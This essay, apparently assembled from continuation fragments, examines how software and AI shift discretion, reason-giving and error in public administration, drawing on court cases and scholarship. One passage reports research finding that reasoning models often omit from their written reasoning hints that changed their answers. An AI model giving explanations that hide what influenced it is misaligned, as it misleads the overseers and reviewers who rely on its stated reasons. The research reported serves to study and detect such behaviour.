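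Engstrom's broader formula, from earlier work with Amit Haim, is that AI moves discretion "up, over, and out". It moves up when managers use software to control front-line staff. It moves over when influence shifts from an agency's lawyers, economists and policy analysts to technologists, and out when the agency buys its software and a company's staff make the design choices. All three could happen at once in the housing agency. A contractor's engineer might pick a fixed threshold without asking a lawyer, and the head of benefits might then approve it and leave caseworkers unable to question it.

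The contractor's engineer isn't an official, so under the narrow definition she has no discretion, however much she decides. The official who accepts the program does have discretion, even if he never asks how it treats back pay. A court or auditor could review his decision to accept the program but might learn little, because he could not explain the threshold. Engstrom admits that the formula oversimplifies. He thinks it is still unclear whether AI reduces or increases front-line discretion, partly because staff who fear losing their professional skills and autonomy resist new systems by working slowly or obscuring the data.

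### Whether software has discretion of its own

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy define discretion as performing tasks that require non-trivial decisions, so they think machines can exercise it too. They want public managers to compare people with AI task by task, on grounds such as cost, quality and fairness.

McCann argues in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that the algorithm itself is not where discretion is exercised. He worries that automation changes the relationships between the people involved in ways that reduce both their discretion and their commitment to the decision. He wants agencies to preserve discretion in the system around the algorithm and to develop new expertise for exercising it.

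This disagreement is partly about what "discretion" means. Young and his co-authors define it by the difficulty of the task, while McCann connects it with moral agency and deliberation, which he does not find in an algorithm. The choice of definition affects whom a reviewer questions. Suppose again that a statistical model scores the tenant's claim at 70 per cent. The agency investigates her if the cut-off is 60 per cent, but not if it is 80 per cent. A manager set the cut-off and can be asked to defend it. Saying that the model used its discretion would hide this, so McCann's usage seems better for deciding who should answer for the result. The other usage is helpful as a warning that the software's work needs checking.

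McCann also warns that algorithms can fetter the discretion that legislatures and the public expect officials to use. Fettering means unlawfully binding a discretionary power in advance, so that nobody considers the individual case. English courts developed this doctrine for human officials. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a government department with power to make grants towards new industrial equipment refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. A department with a great many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

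The same test applies to software. Suppose the housing law said that the agency "may" exclude exceptional payments. A program could then apply the threshold of twice the usual wage to every claim, as long as the tenant could write in about her back pay and reach someone with the power and willingness to depart from it. If her letter went to an inbox that nobody read, the agency would be fettering its discretion, just as it would if a clerk threw every such letter away.

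### A software setting that did the work of a rule

The examiners who make the first decision on American disability claims once used a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. The Social Security Administration (SSA) began installing it nationwide in 2009, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011). The program was meant to make sure that examiners considered every relevant policy, and it produced a written explanation of each decision. The Inspector General's office recorded elsewhere that one of SSA's aims was "consistency and conformity in rationale format".

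The last step in deciding a disability claim is to ask whether someone who can't return to an old job could do other work. Examiners use a set of published rules, mostly in tables, which Social Security Administration (SSA) staff call the grid. SSA's *Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024) gives the example of a 55-year-old with a high school education and a history of unskilled work who can now manage only light work. In SSA's terms, the rule matching those facts "directs" a determination of "disabled", so the examiner must allow the claim. When no rule matches the facts, the examiner uses the grid only as a "framework" and still has to judge whether there are enough jobs the claimant could do.

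Rule 204.00 is unusual because it involves limitations other than physical strength. The Social Security Administration's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2016) describes a claimant with visual and mental impairments who feels anxious in crowds and can't work with the public, but can work with colleagues and supervisors. It concludes that enough unskilled work remains open to the claimant and that the examiner should refuse the claim. Another examiner could plausibly weigh the same limitations differently.

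Talbert (2026), a data scientist, reports in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that version 9.0 of eCAT prevented examiners from using rule 204.00 to direct a determination. Talbert objects that SSA changed how its regulation worked in every case by altering a setting, without amending the regulation. The program also produced the explanation that judges later read. If it blocked a line of reasoning, that reasoning would be missing from the file, and a judge could not tell that the software was the cause.

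This example is weaker than it appears because the program may only have enforced a policy that SSA had already adopted. SSA's written instructions, at least in their 2024 text, contain the same prohibition and state that rule 204.00 "never directs a determination", but it is unclear whether the instruction or the setting came first. The setting also protected judgment, because an examiner who couldn't treat the rule as conclusive had to think about what work the claimant could do.

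Examiners also had some room to explain their decisions. The Social Security Administration's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)* mentions eCAT text boxes where they described, for example, how they had treated a claimant close to an age limit. A September 2024 archive note on the same page records that eCAT no longer exists, although Talbert describes it as still in use.

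Some evidence suggests that eCAT changed results. The SSA Office of the Inspector General sampled 500 claims that examiners had decided in 2010 without a medical consultant's approval. Examiners allowed 39.1 per cent of the 366 claims they handled with eCAT and 50 per cent of the 134 they handled without it. The auditors also found 11 places where examiners had failed to address a relevant policy, all in claims handled without eCAT.

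The two groups of claims had similar characteristics, but examiners could choose whether to use eCAT, and nobody assigned claims at random. With so few claims, the true difference in allowance rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percentage points. The auditors also did not check which decisions were correct, so the lower rate could mean fewer mistaken awards or more mistaken refusals. Staff told them that "bad examiners are still bad examiners even if they use eCAT".

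Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) provides a clearer example of a setting that removed a choice. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make about detaining people. Talbert cites a study which estimated that this halved releases. Whoever approved the change set policy for thousands of people without a formal rule.

### Policy written into code

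In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron pointed out that programmers have to interpret a law to translate it into code, and any mistake they make becomes the policy the agency applies. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take public comments before making it binding, but programmers do neither. In one of Citron's examples, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Where those rules contradicted the law, they were errors rather than uses of discretion, because no official could lawfully have chosen them.

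Citron and Ryan Calo, another law professor, added a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies wide powers partly because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to circumstances. They argue that an agency whose staff can neither explain nor adjust the software that makes its decisions has given up the qualities that justified its power.

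The US Supreme Court had already dealt with a paper version of the problem, the Social Security Administration (SSA) grid, in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). According to the SSA's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), the agency published the grid in 1979 "to increase the consistency" of disability decisions. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, lost her claim because the grid indicated that jobs existed for someone of her age, education and capacity. A federal appeals court held that the SSA should have identified specific jobs she could do.

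The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It accepted that the law entitled Campbell to an individual assessment of her abilities. But the number of jobs in the country for people with given abilities doesn't depend on who is claiming, so the Court held that SSA could settle that question once, by a general rule, instead of at every hearing. Engstrom reads the decision as approving what amounts to a coarse algorithm in place of much human discretion, provided that claimants can present information about themselves before the judge applies it.

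*Campbell* answers much of the objection about procedure. SSA had published its proposal and invited comments, and people debated whether the grid would discriminate against the young, ignore local job conditions or treat every claimant as an average person. The same consultation would have served if SSA had put the tables into software. An agency can also hide a policy in a staff manual as easily as in code. Talbert accepts that not every setting needs public comment, because federal law exempts rules about an agency's internal organisation and procedure.

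The case is less reassuring on expertise. SSA defended the grid as the product of "considerable agency expertise developed over many years". People who knew disability claims had put their knowledge into the tables, and judges could recognise a claimant whom the tables did not fit. Calo and Citron's objection is stronger against a small agency that buys a program and employs nobody who understands it. Engstrom thinks it plausible that crude systems in such agencies will prove a bigger problem than the opacity of advanced AI. But an agency would lose its expertise in the same way if it paid a private firm of human assessors and kept no staff able to judge their work.

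The grid also moved discretion upwards without a computer, because SSA transferred part of the decision from its judges to the people who drafted the tables. Moving discretion upwards therefore doesn't by itself make automated decisions different in kind. Talbert claims that the constraint in a program like eCAT is "different in kind" because the agency fixes it in advance, it applies uniformly, and the examiner can't adjust it. But SSA also fixed the paper grid in advance and applied it nationwide. The remaining difference is that a judge could find that the grid didn't fit a claimant, while an examiner's software may not offer that option. Agencies can build it in, with a text box or a button that sends the file to someone who may depart from the rule, so leaving it out is their choice and not a consequence of automation.

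Moving choices to the design stage could even make them easier to review. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, Justice Rehnquist argued that an agency's refusal to act gives a court nothing definite to examine. Engstrom points out that software for selecting enforcement targets could give courts something to examine, because it can reveal patterns and error rates that were hard to see when inspectors worked separately. But he expects almost any challenge to such software to fail under current American law.

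### How much human judgment the law requires

Courts and legislatures have disagreed about what a person must do for a decision to be lawful. In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a tax officer entered information into a template system and did not read the computer-generated letter before it went out. The letter stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Mr Pintarich paid it. The tax office then demanded further interest and said it had never decided to waive any.

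Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter appeared to express a conclusion, but the officer had never considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision.

Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision can't stay fixed when technology now lets agencies make some decisions partly or wholly without human mental input. He thought that letting an agency disown an official letter that on its face announced a decision would undermine basic principles of administrative law.

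The dissent seems more persuasive for automated decisions generally. If Bovens and Zouridis are right, most of the thinking behind such a decision happens when people design the system, so it makes little sense to look for it when the letter goes out. The majority's test also lets an agency escape the consequences of a template that it chose and the taxpayer could not check. But the majority was reasonably concerned that a misplaced paragraph in a template could otherwise give away public money that nobody with authority had agreed to give up. Legislation can settle the matter in advance, as Daly pointed out, and Australian social security law treats certain computer decisions as decisions of the responsible official.

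Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, permitted a fully automated administrative act only where another legal provision allowed it and the authority had neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. In Covilla's example of the rotten fruit, discretion is the choice of how to respond, and a margin of assessment would be room to judge whether the fruit is rotten.

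The German exclusion therefore does not cover a good deal of human judgment. German courts normally assume that a vague word such as "exceptional" has one correct application in each case, and that they can fully review whether the agency got it right. An agency applying the word has no margin of assessment, so section 35a would not stop it from using a program, even though a caseworker would have to think hard about the same claim. Dworkin's sergeant, looking for his five most experienced men, would be in the same position. Germany's separate provisions for tax and social benefits, where mass decisions are common, do not mention discretion as enacted. They allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

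Under amendments to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in May 2023, an authority may automate a decision if it has judged beforehand that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. A Finnish housing agency could have a caseworker decide whether back pay was exceptional and let the program do the rest. The software must follow rules that people have drawn up in advance, which seems to rule out a model that has learned its rules from past decisions. The law thus makes the relocated choice explicit, because someone at the authority has to judge which matters need no individual consideration. That judgment can affect far more people than any caseworker's.

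### Vague standards and language models

The argument that discretion moves to the designers works best when designers write the rules. But Engstrom observes that governments now automate tasks once thought too complex to encode. A language model can answer a question about "exceptional" payments even if nobody has defined the word. In 2025, American officials used ChatGPT in much this way to judge which humanities grants concerned diversity, equity and inclusion. If the housing agency did the same, the model could rule on the tenant's back pay without anyone there having to choose first between a wage threshold and the employer's label.

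*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, examines a similar gap in how developers train these models. Developers often ask people or other models to judge which of two answers is better or safer according to a set of principles. The principles sometimes conflict or fail to settle the matter, so the judges have to use discretion, a term borrowed from law. Buyl and colleagues measured how people and models used this discretion on sets of safety-related answers. The models developed their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles rather than simply copying the human judges.

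Those experiments concerned chatbot answers, so they don't show how a model would treat back pay, but they do weaken the claim that every automated outcome can be traced to a designer's choice. If the program uses if-then rules, a reviewer who asks why it counted the tenant's back pay as ordinary income can look for the person who wrote that rule. If it uses a language model, an official chose the model and gave it the word "exceptional", and the people who judged its training answers influenced how it responds without thinking about housing benefit, but perhaps none of them decided that back pay is ordinary income.

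Under the narrow definition, the model still has no discretion, because it is not an official and the law gives it no freedom to choose. But the individual case again calls for something like judgment, and the result may vary with the model or the wording of the instructions. Using a language model is therefore closer to hiring a caseworker than to writing a rule. The agency doesn't know in advance how either will interpret "exceptional", and it learns how a caseworker does by checking her work. It could test a language model more thoroughly, by running a thousand invented claims through it before the first real one, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions. If the agency then tightened the instructions until the model treated all back pay alike, it would have written a rule. Where the law gives the agency discretion, it would still have to listen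 to claimants who said that the rule did not fit them.

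## Reasons and opacity in officials and machines

A caseworker who refuses the tenant's claim can tell a tribunal why she thought back pay was not exceptional. If a complex statistical model refuses it, perhaps nobody can. One argument for treating automated decisions as a new kind of problem starts from this contrast:

1. A reviewer needs the reasons for a decision in order to review it.
2. Officials can give their reasons.
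3. Some machines cannot give reasons, and nobody can give them on the machine's behalf.
4. So nobody could properly review some automated decisions, even if the law allowed it and someone tried.

If this is right, the tenant is worse off than the many disability claimants who never go to court. A judge would have had something to examine if those claimants had appealed, but a tribunal hearing the tenant's appeal would not. But the argument depends on all three of its premises, and each is only partly true.

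### Whether review needs reasons

A tribunal that decides the tenant's claim afresh doesn't need the caseworker's reasons, because it can work out whether she qualifies from the payslips, the employer's letter and the housing law. An auditor who redecides a random sample of files doesn't need the reasons either, and neither reviewer has to know whether a person, a program or a coin toss produced the first decision.

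Courts that check only whether a decision was lawful can also manage without reasons to some extent. Cobbe and colleagues note that English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although withholding them can be unlawful when the decision is serious. Judges mostly examine how the agency reached its decision, including whether the right person made it, whether she considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, whether her facts were accurate and whether she appeared biased.

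Reasons matter more where an official has discretion. Covilla's health authority may fine a vendor of rotten fruit or close his shop. Both responses are lawful, so a court can't find a mistake just by looking at the outcome. If the official closed the shop because she dislikes the vendor's religion, only her reason makes the closure unlawful.

People also need to know the reasons for a decision to judge whether to ask for review. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (2026), discusses a hypothetical restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, whose story legal scholars adapted from a Dutch case. She applies online for a pandemic bonus, and the website displays a message that she does not qualify, without explanation. It doesn't let her correct the form or submit another. The office later tells her that the message was its formal refusal. She can't tell whether she failed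 a condition or mistyped a number, so she has little idea whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

A stated reason can also expose a mistake that is obvious even to people without legal or technical training. In Arkansas, an algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", according to Arvind Salem's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

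Conticelli thinks the bonus website probably applied fixed rules. If so, the agency could easily have told Mrs Ratatouille which condition she had failed. It chose not to, and an official with a rubber stamp could have left her just as ignorant.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms: secrecy, the reader's lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the model.

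Secrecy usually protects a company's commercial interests. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because a private supplier owned the system. If the supplier handed over the code but the tenant couldn't read it, the obstacle would be lack of skill. Complexity is harder to overcome, because even an expert with full access may be unable to explain how the model reached its result.

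Fixed-rule systems are usually simple enough for a programmer to trace a refusal to the rule behind it. But a supplier can keep even simple rules secret, and most claimants can't read code. A system can also accumulate so many rules that tracing them becomes impractical, as the Dutch tax and child benefit agencies found.

Statistical models vary in how easy they are to check. A model that adds up points for five facts about a claim is about as easy to check as a tax form. Another might combine thousands of facts using millions of adjustable numbers, so that the effect of each fact depends on all the others. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the engineers of such a model can say which data they trained it on, what it predicts and how often it was wrong in tests. But they can't explain in ordinary concepts how the facts of one case led to its result.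 Language models have the same limitation.

Secrecy and reviewers' lack of expertise also obstruct the review of officials' decisions. The American government refused Luis Asencio-Cordero a visa, and he waited nearly three years to learn what it suspected him of. A judge without medical training may need a doctor to explain a disability file. The remedies for software are much the same: an order to disclose and an expert to interpret. If opacity makes automated decisions different in kind, the reason must be complexity, so the argument does not apply to most fixed-rule systems.

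Cobbe and colleagues also identify sources of opacity that have little to do with technology. Staff may not think to record why they bought a system or who approved its settings. An agency can, deliberately or not, give a reviewer so many documents that she can't find the important ones.

### Whether officials can give their reasons

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often hold software to a higher standard of transparency than people. A judge can explain why she refused bail by saying that the defendant absconded last time, without describing what happened in her brain. Zerilli and his co-authors think that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and therefore demand too much of machines. They still think automated decisions should be explained, but in the way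 people explain their own decisions to one another, by giving aims and considerations. Such an explanation need not describe the machine's inner workings.

Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed much of it in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied it could have mattered. In other experiments, people's explanations resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people often explain their choices from general beliefs about what influences people, not by observing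 their own thinking.

These results don't show that officials usually misreport their reasons. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any explanation they gave about the fabric was bound to be wrong. A caseworker, however, has a statute and payslips that could have persuaded her. But the wide differences between immigration judges suggest that something other than law and evidence affects many decisions, and written reasons are unlikely to mention it.

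American courts generally don't try to find out what an official was thinking beyond the reasons the official gave. *United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned the maximum fees the Secretary of Agriculture had set for agents selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The trial court let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary about how he had studied the evidence and consulted his staff. The Supreme Court held that he should not have faced those questions. Justice Frankfurter compared him to a judge, who can't be cross-examined about how she reached a judgment.

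In *Overton Park*, the Memphis highway case, the Court said that officials who recorded findings when they made a decision can be questioned about their thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Where no such findings exist, questioning the officials may be the only way to review the decision.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows that courts can sometimes reject a false reason. The Secretary of Commerce said he wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court decided that the official explanation was contrived and sent the matter back. But the Court had emails, memos and testimony from a prominent political dispute, and the tenant is unlikely to find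 anything comparable about her caseworker.

An official's stated reasons are useful even if courts rarely discover her true motives, because they commit the agency to a position. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), an American court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds that the agency gave when it acted. Suppose the caseworker writes that back pay is not exceptional because it is payment for ordinary work. The tenant can reply that the legal test is whether the payment was exceptional, not whether the work was, and a tribunal can decide who is right. Under *Chenery*, the agency couldn't abandon that reason in court and argue instead that the tenant had applied late. This holds even if the caseworker really refused because she was tired or disliked the tenant's tone.

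The double-standard argument is therefore persuasive against anyone who demands a complete causal account of an automated decision. But it does not show that an agency using software can omit its reasons, because legal reasons have uses besides describing what caused a decision.

An agency could try to supply such reasons itself. After a complex model refuses the tenant's claim, an official could read her file and write a justification the agency is prepared to defend. If the official is free to disagree with the model, the decision is no longer automated. But if the official must justify whatever the model produces, the tribunal gets an argument to test but learns little about what caused the refusal. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, see a similar danger in software that works backwards from a result to a plausible justification. The considerations behind the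 result could then differ from those that developers had trained the software to present as legitimate.

### What language models' explanations leave out

Language models can write reasons as fluently as a caseworker can, and researchers have tested whether those reasons include what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

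The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions, first on their own and then with a hint towards a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another hid the answer in data attached to the question. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether it acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning, and they adjusted the results for switches that could have happened by chance. On average, Claude acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint. Further training on difficult tasks raised the rate of acknowledgement at first, but it levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

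Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Exam questions with planted hints also differ considerably from benefit claims. Reasoning that omits a hint may still contain a sound argument for the answer, which a tribunal could assess. A greater worry is that something irrelevant, such as the tenant's name or neighbourhood, could influence a model as the hints did, while the refusal letter mentioned only her income.

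That worry applies to caseworkers too, and it may be easier to investigate in a model, provided the agency keeps the version it used and lets someone test it. The researchers identified the hint's influence by running the same question with and without it. An agency could likewise run the tenant's file through its model a thousand times under different names and see whether the result changed. It can't repeat the test on a caseworker, who would remember the file. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced their shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order.

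### Whether an AI-based decision is arbitrary

The Administrative Procedure Act requires American courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. It must not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignore an important aspect of the problem.

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think an agency that relies on a complex model could meet this standard by explaining how it designed the model and showing that the model performed well in tests. They argue that courts have never had to look into administrators' minds, which is consistent with *Morgan*. *Machine Rulemaking* accepts that such evidence will probably satisfy the courts but doubts that it will always prevent arbitrary results.

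Two of its invented examples show when the doubt arises. In one, the output of a model at the Securities and Exchange Commission shows that companies that do a certain kind of short-term securities lending often seem likely to break the law. Staff check this against past enforcement cases and their own knowledge of the market, and the Commission then adopts a rule requiring those companies to disclose more. A court can review this rule like any other, because officials can defend it without mentioning the model.

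In the other example, an FDA model predicts that drugs are dangerous for children if they are taken by mouth, have a particular chemical structure and contain certain ingredients. Nobody knows why the combination would be harmful, and past data do not confirm that it is, but the model has predicted other side effects well. The FDA requires extra testing of any drug with all three features. It can defend the model's general record but can't give a medical reason for this rule.

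A well-designed model can still produce bad results. Amazon spent years developing a model to select job applicants and abandoned it after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The FDA could also train a model on every factor that Congress wanted the agency to consider and still not know whether the model gave any weight to a particular factor. *Machine Rulemaking* contrasts this with a court's review of a conventional model of the beluga whale population in Cook Inlet, Alaska. That model included an allowance for belugas eaten by killer whales, and a judge could discuss this allowance without understanding the statistics.

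Courts may also be too ready to trust an agency's technical judgment. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". *Machine Rulemaking* objects that the FDA is expert in drugs, not in designing machine-learning models. The Court also deferred because the question was uncertain, not because the agency's tool was complicated. If an agency uses a model to find the date of a claimant's last medical appointment, a clerk can check the answer against the file, so courts have no special reason to defer.

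*Machine Rulemaking* argues that an official who gave no reasons would still be less arbitrary than a machine, because officials know that a manager or judge may ask them to explain themselves. It adds that an official acting in good faith would realise something was wrong if she were delaying only the claims of people called Daniel. The first argument is weaker where officials have little reason to expect a check. The second is fair, although a simple monthly count of delayed claims would also reveal the pattern. *Machine Rulemaking* proposes that agencies publish yearly reports on their models' errors and odd results, and that people be able to challenge an agency's decision to keep using a model.

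Salem offers a different reason for being stricter with machines. Courts put up with the opacity of officials because government can't do without people, but no agency has to use AI. He also notes that suppliers' contracts often prevent agencies from examining a model's training data, so officials may not know whether improper factors influenced it. An agency could reasonably refuse to buy a system on those terms. The argument from necessity is much stronger when the agency could use a simpler program that does the job nearly as well, and whose rules anyone with some training can follow, than when the only realistic alternative is an overworked official whose decisions nobody checks.

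### Reviewing the process around a model

Cobbe and colleagues suggest a way to review automated decisions with little need to explain the model. They divide the process into four stages and ask which records would help a reviewer at each. Those records might reveal problems in the tenant's case.

| Stage | Useful records | A problem they might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, legal basis, risk assessment and contract | The agency bought the model to select claims for investigation but uses it to refuse them. |
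| Model building | Where the data came from, which facts the developers chose, and the test results | Hardly any of the past claims used for training involved back pay. |
| Decision-making | The facts entered, the result, and what staff did with it | The payroll data gave six months' pay as one month's income without saying so. |
| Investigation | Earlier audits and what the agency did about them | An auditor had already warned about claimants with irregular wages. |

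A court could use these records to apply familiar legal tests, such as whether the agency considered irrelevant matters. It could look at which facts the developers chose, what data they trained the model on and what staff entered about the tenant. The agency must record what its staff actually do, because their daily practice often departs from the manual. It should also record contested choices, such as its definition of fairness. In an American dispute over software that predicted reoffending, the developers and their critics used different definitions of fairness, and the software could not satisfy both.

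Cobbe and her co-authors don't want agencies to record everything, because indiscriminate records would endanger claimants' privacy and make the important documents harder to find. They also acknowledge that even good records may not give a definitive understanding of how a process works, and that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them.

Even if the records show that the agency trained the model on suitable data, tested it properly and entered the tenant's details correctly, she still won't know why the model refused her claim, and the refusal may still be wrong. A tribunal can correct a wrong refusal by deciding the claim afresh. Correction is harder if the law lets the agency choose between several outcomes and lets the tribunal decide only whether the choice was lawful. The argument from opacity is strongest in such cases, because nobody can state the reason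 for the outcome and the outcome alone does not reveal an error.

Human decisions can have that problem too. Suppose nine officials award grants by secret ballot and keep no minutes. Each may have had a different reason, and nobody can say why the majority refused a particular applicant. *Morgan* would usually prevent a court from questioning the nine afterwards, and their memories might be unreliable anyway. The obvious remedy is to stop using secret ballots for decisions that need reasons, and an agency can likewise stop using complex models for them.

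### French and Italian courts on opaque software

The French Constitutional Council, which examines whether laws are constitutional, adopted a version of that remedy in June 2018. It was reviewing a law that let public bodies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Opponents argued that officials would give up their duty to assess each person's situation, and that self-learning algorithms could change their own rules until nobody knew which rules applied.

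The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. An agency must tell people that an algorithm produced the decision, and must explain the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If it can't explain them without revealing protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. It also may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, in such decisions. A person who appeals within the administration is entitled to a decision that does not rest only on the algorithm, and a court can require the agency to disclose how the algorithm works.

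The Council also held that the agency must understand the system, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval therefore can't be the sole basis of a decision. The EU's Court of Justice later took a similar view of self-learning systems in a case about Belgian airline passenger records, although Galetta and Hofmann think the Court meant to exclude only technology that humans can't effectively review.

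The French restriction on self-revising systems, read literally, does not apply to a complex model that developers train once and then leave unchanged. But the agency would still have to explain in detail how the model processed the tenant's case, and it might be unable to. The duty to explain addresses the problem more directly than the restriction does, since a model can stay the same and still be impossible to explain.

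According to *France* (2026), French law also lets people ask to see public algorithms, which a 2016 law treats as administrative documents. Galetta and Hofmann find the early results disappointing, because knowing how a system works in general may not help someone understand why she was refused.

As part of a school reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, and AlgorithmWatch reports that it sent thousands of them to the wrong places in 2016. Teachers sued the ministry and its regional office for Puglia, and the case reached the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, which ruled in judgment no. 2270 (2019). The court welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures, which MediaLaws describes as a U-turn in Italian case law. But it required the algorithm's rules to be fully knowable, including who wrote them,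 how they worked and which data they used. It also required that judges be able to review how the authority built the algorithm, what data it entered and whether the results were reasonable. The court found the procedure defective because nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts, so it did not have to establish what had gone wrong inside the algorithm.

The French ruling restricts which systems may decide alone and guarantees a decision by other means to people who appeal. The Italian ruling allows automation more readily but makes unexplained results a ground for cancelling a decision. The French approach would help the tenant even if nobody could explain the model, but only if she appealed. The Italian approach may give an agency more reason to choose software it can explain, because each unexplained decision could fail in court. But the teachers' algorithm apparently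 followed rules that people had written, so somebody could in principle have explained it. The Italian court therefore did not have to decide what full knowability would mean for a model that nobody can explain.

Italian courts have since applied the requirement to ordinary calculations. A recipient of farm payments for mountain areas challenged two notices in which the payments agency AGEA recalculated the sums for 2018 and 2019 and demanded some of the money back. According to Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania, Naples, Sec. III, November 14, 2022*, the court praised algorithms for their certainty and fairness but held that using one can't reduce a person's procedural rights. It annulled the demands because AGEA had referred only to a "new algorithm" without explaining which one it was or how it worked. The recipient would have known no more if an official had done the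 sums by hand and written "new calculation".

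## Scale and repeated error

A caseworker who misunderstands the word "exceptional" can harm only the claimants whose files she handles. If a programmer makes the same mistake, the software refuses every claimant with similar back pay, and refuses them again when they reapply. A similar mistake affected hundreds of thousands of cases in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their income. But officials can also repeat one another's mistakes, and how often they do so affects whether scale distinguishes software from officials.

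### The argument about arbitrary rules

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, set out the moral argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They start with employers and lenders, who are largely free to choose their own criteria. A hiring manager might interview only people who wear purple shoelaces. Creel and Hellman call this rule arbitrary because the manager has good evidence that it serves her own aims badly. But they deny that it wrongs an applicant with brown shoelaces, since she has no duty to him to pursue her own interests efficiently. She would wrong him if she rejected him for his race, or perhaps if she had advertised different criteria, but the rule's arbitrariness would not be the reason in either case.

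Their view changes when many employers screen applicants with the same program. Programs can easily pick up something like the shoelace rule from accidents in their training data. One system seemed to recognise pneumonia in lung scans but had learned to look for the word "PORTABLE", which a scanner used in ambulances stamped on its images. A hiring program could mark down every graduate of a college because the few in its training data happened to be poor employees. A good candidate from that college loses one job if a single firm uses the program, but she may find no work in the industry if every firm does. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone so widely needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule can't provide one. Even a useful rule might not justify exclusion this wide, so they object mainly to the repetition.

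They therefore propose using randomness to keep the same errors from repeating. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate but wrong about different people. If one model wrongly rejects Alice and another wrongly rejects Juan, an employer could choose between the models at random for each decision. Both candidates would then get some interviews, and the employer would lose little or no accuracy.

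The argument applies only partly to public agencies. A tenant who meets the legal conditions for housing benefit has a right to it, so even one mistaken refusal wrongs her, and a lottery between two models would still deny her money she is legally owed. She also can't apply to a rival agency. Her other chances come from reapplying, renewing her claim each year, or dealing with other public bodies, which may use the same supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2023, eight of the ten largest American federal agencies used hiring software from one company, HireVue. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes such sharing partly to the cost of building a system, which few organisations can afford.

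### Ten thousand valid claims

Suppose 10,000 people have valid claims for housing benefit and the agency wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, or 500 people. Each of the 500 applies again on the same facts, and anyone refused again applies a third time.

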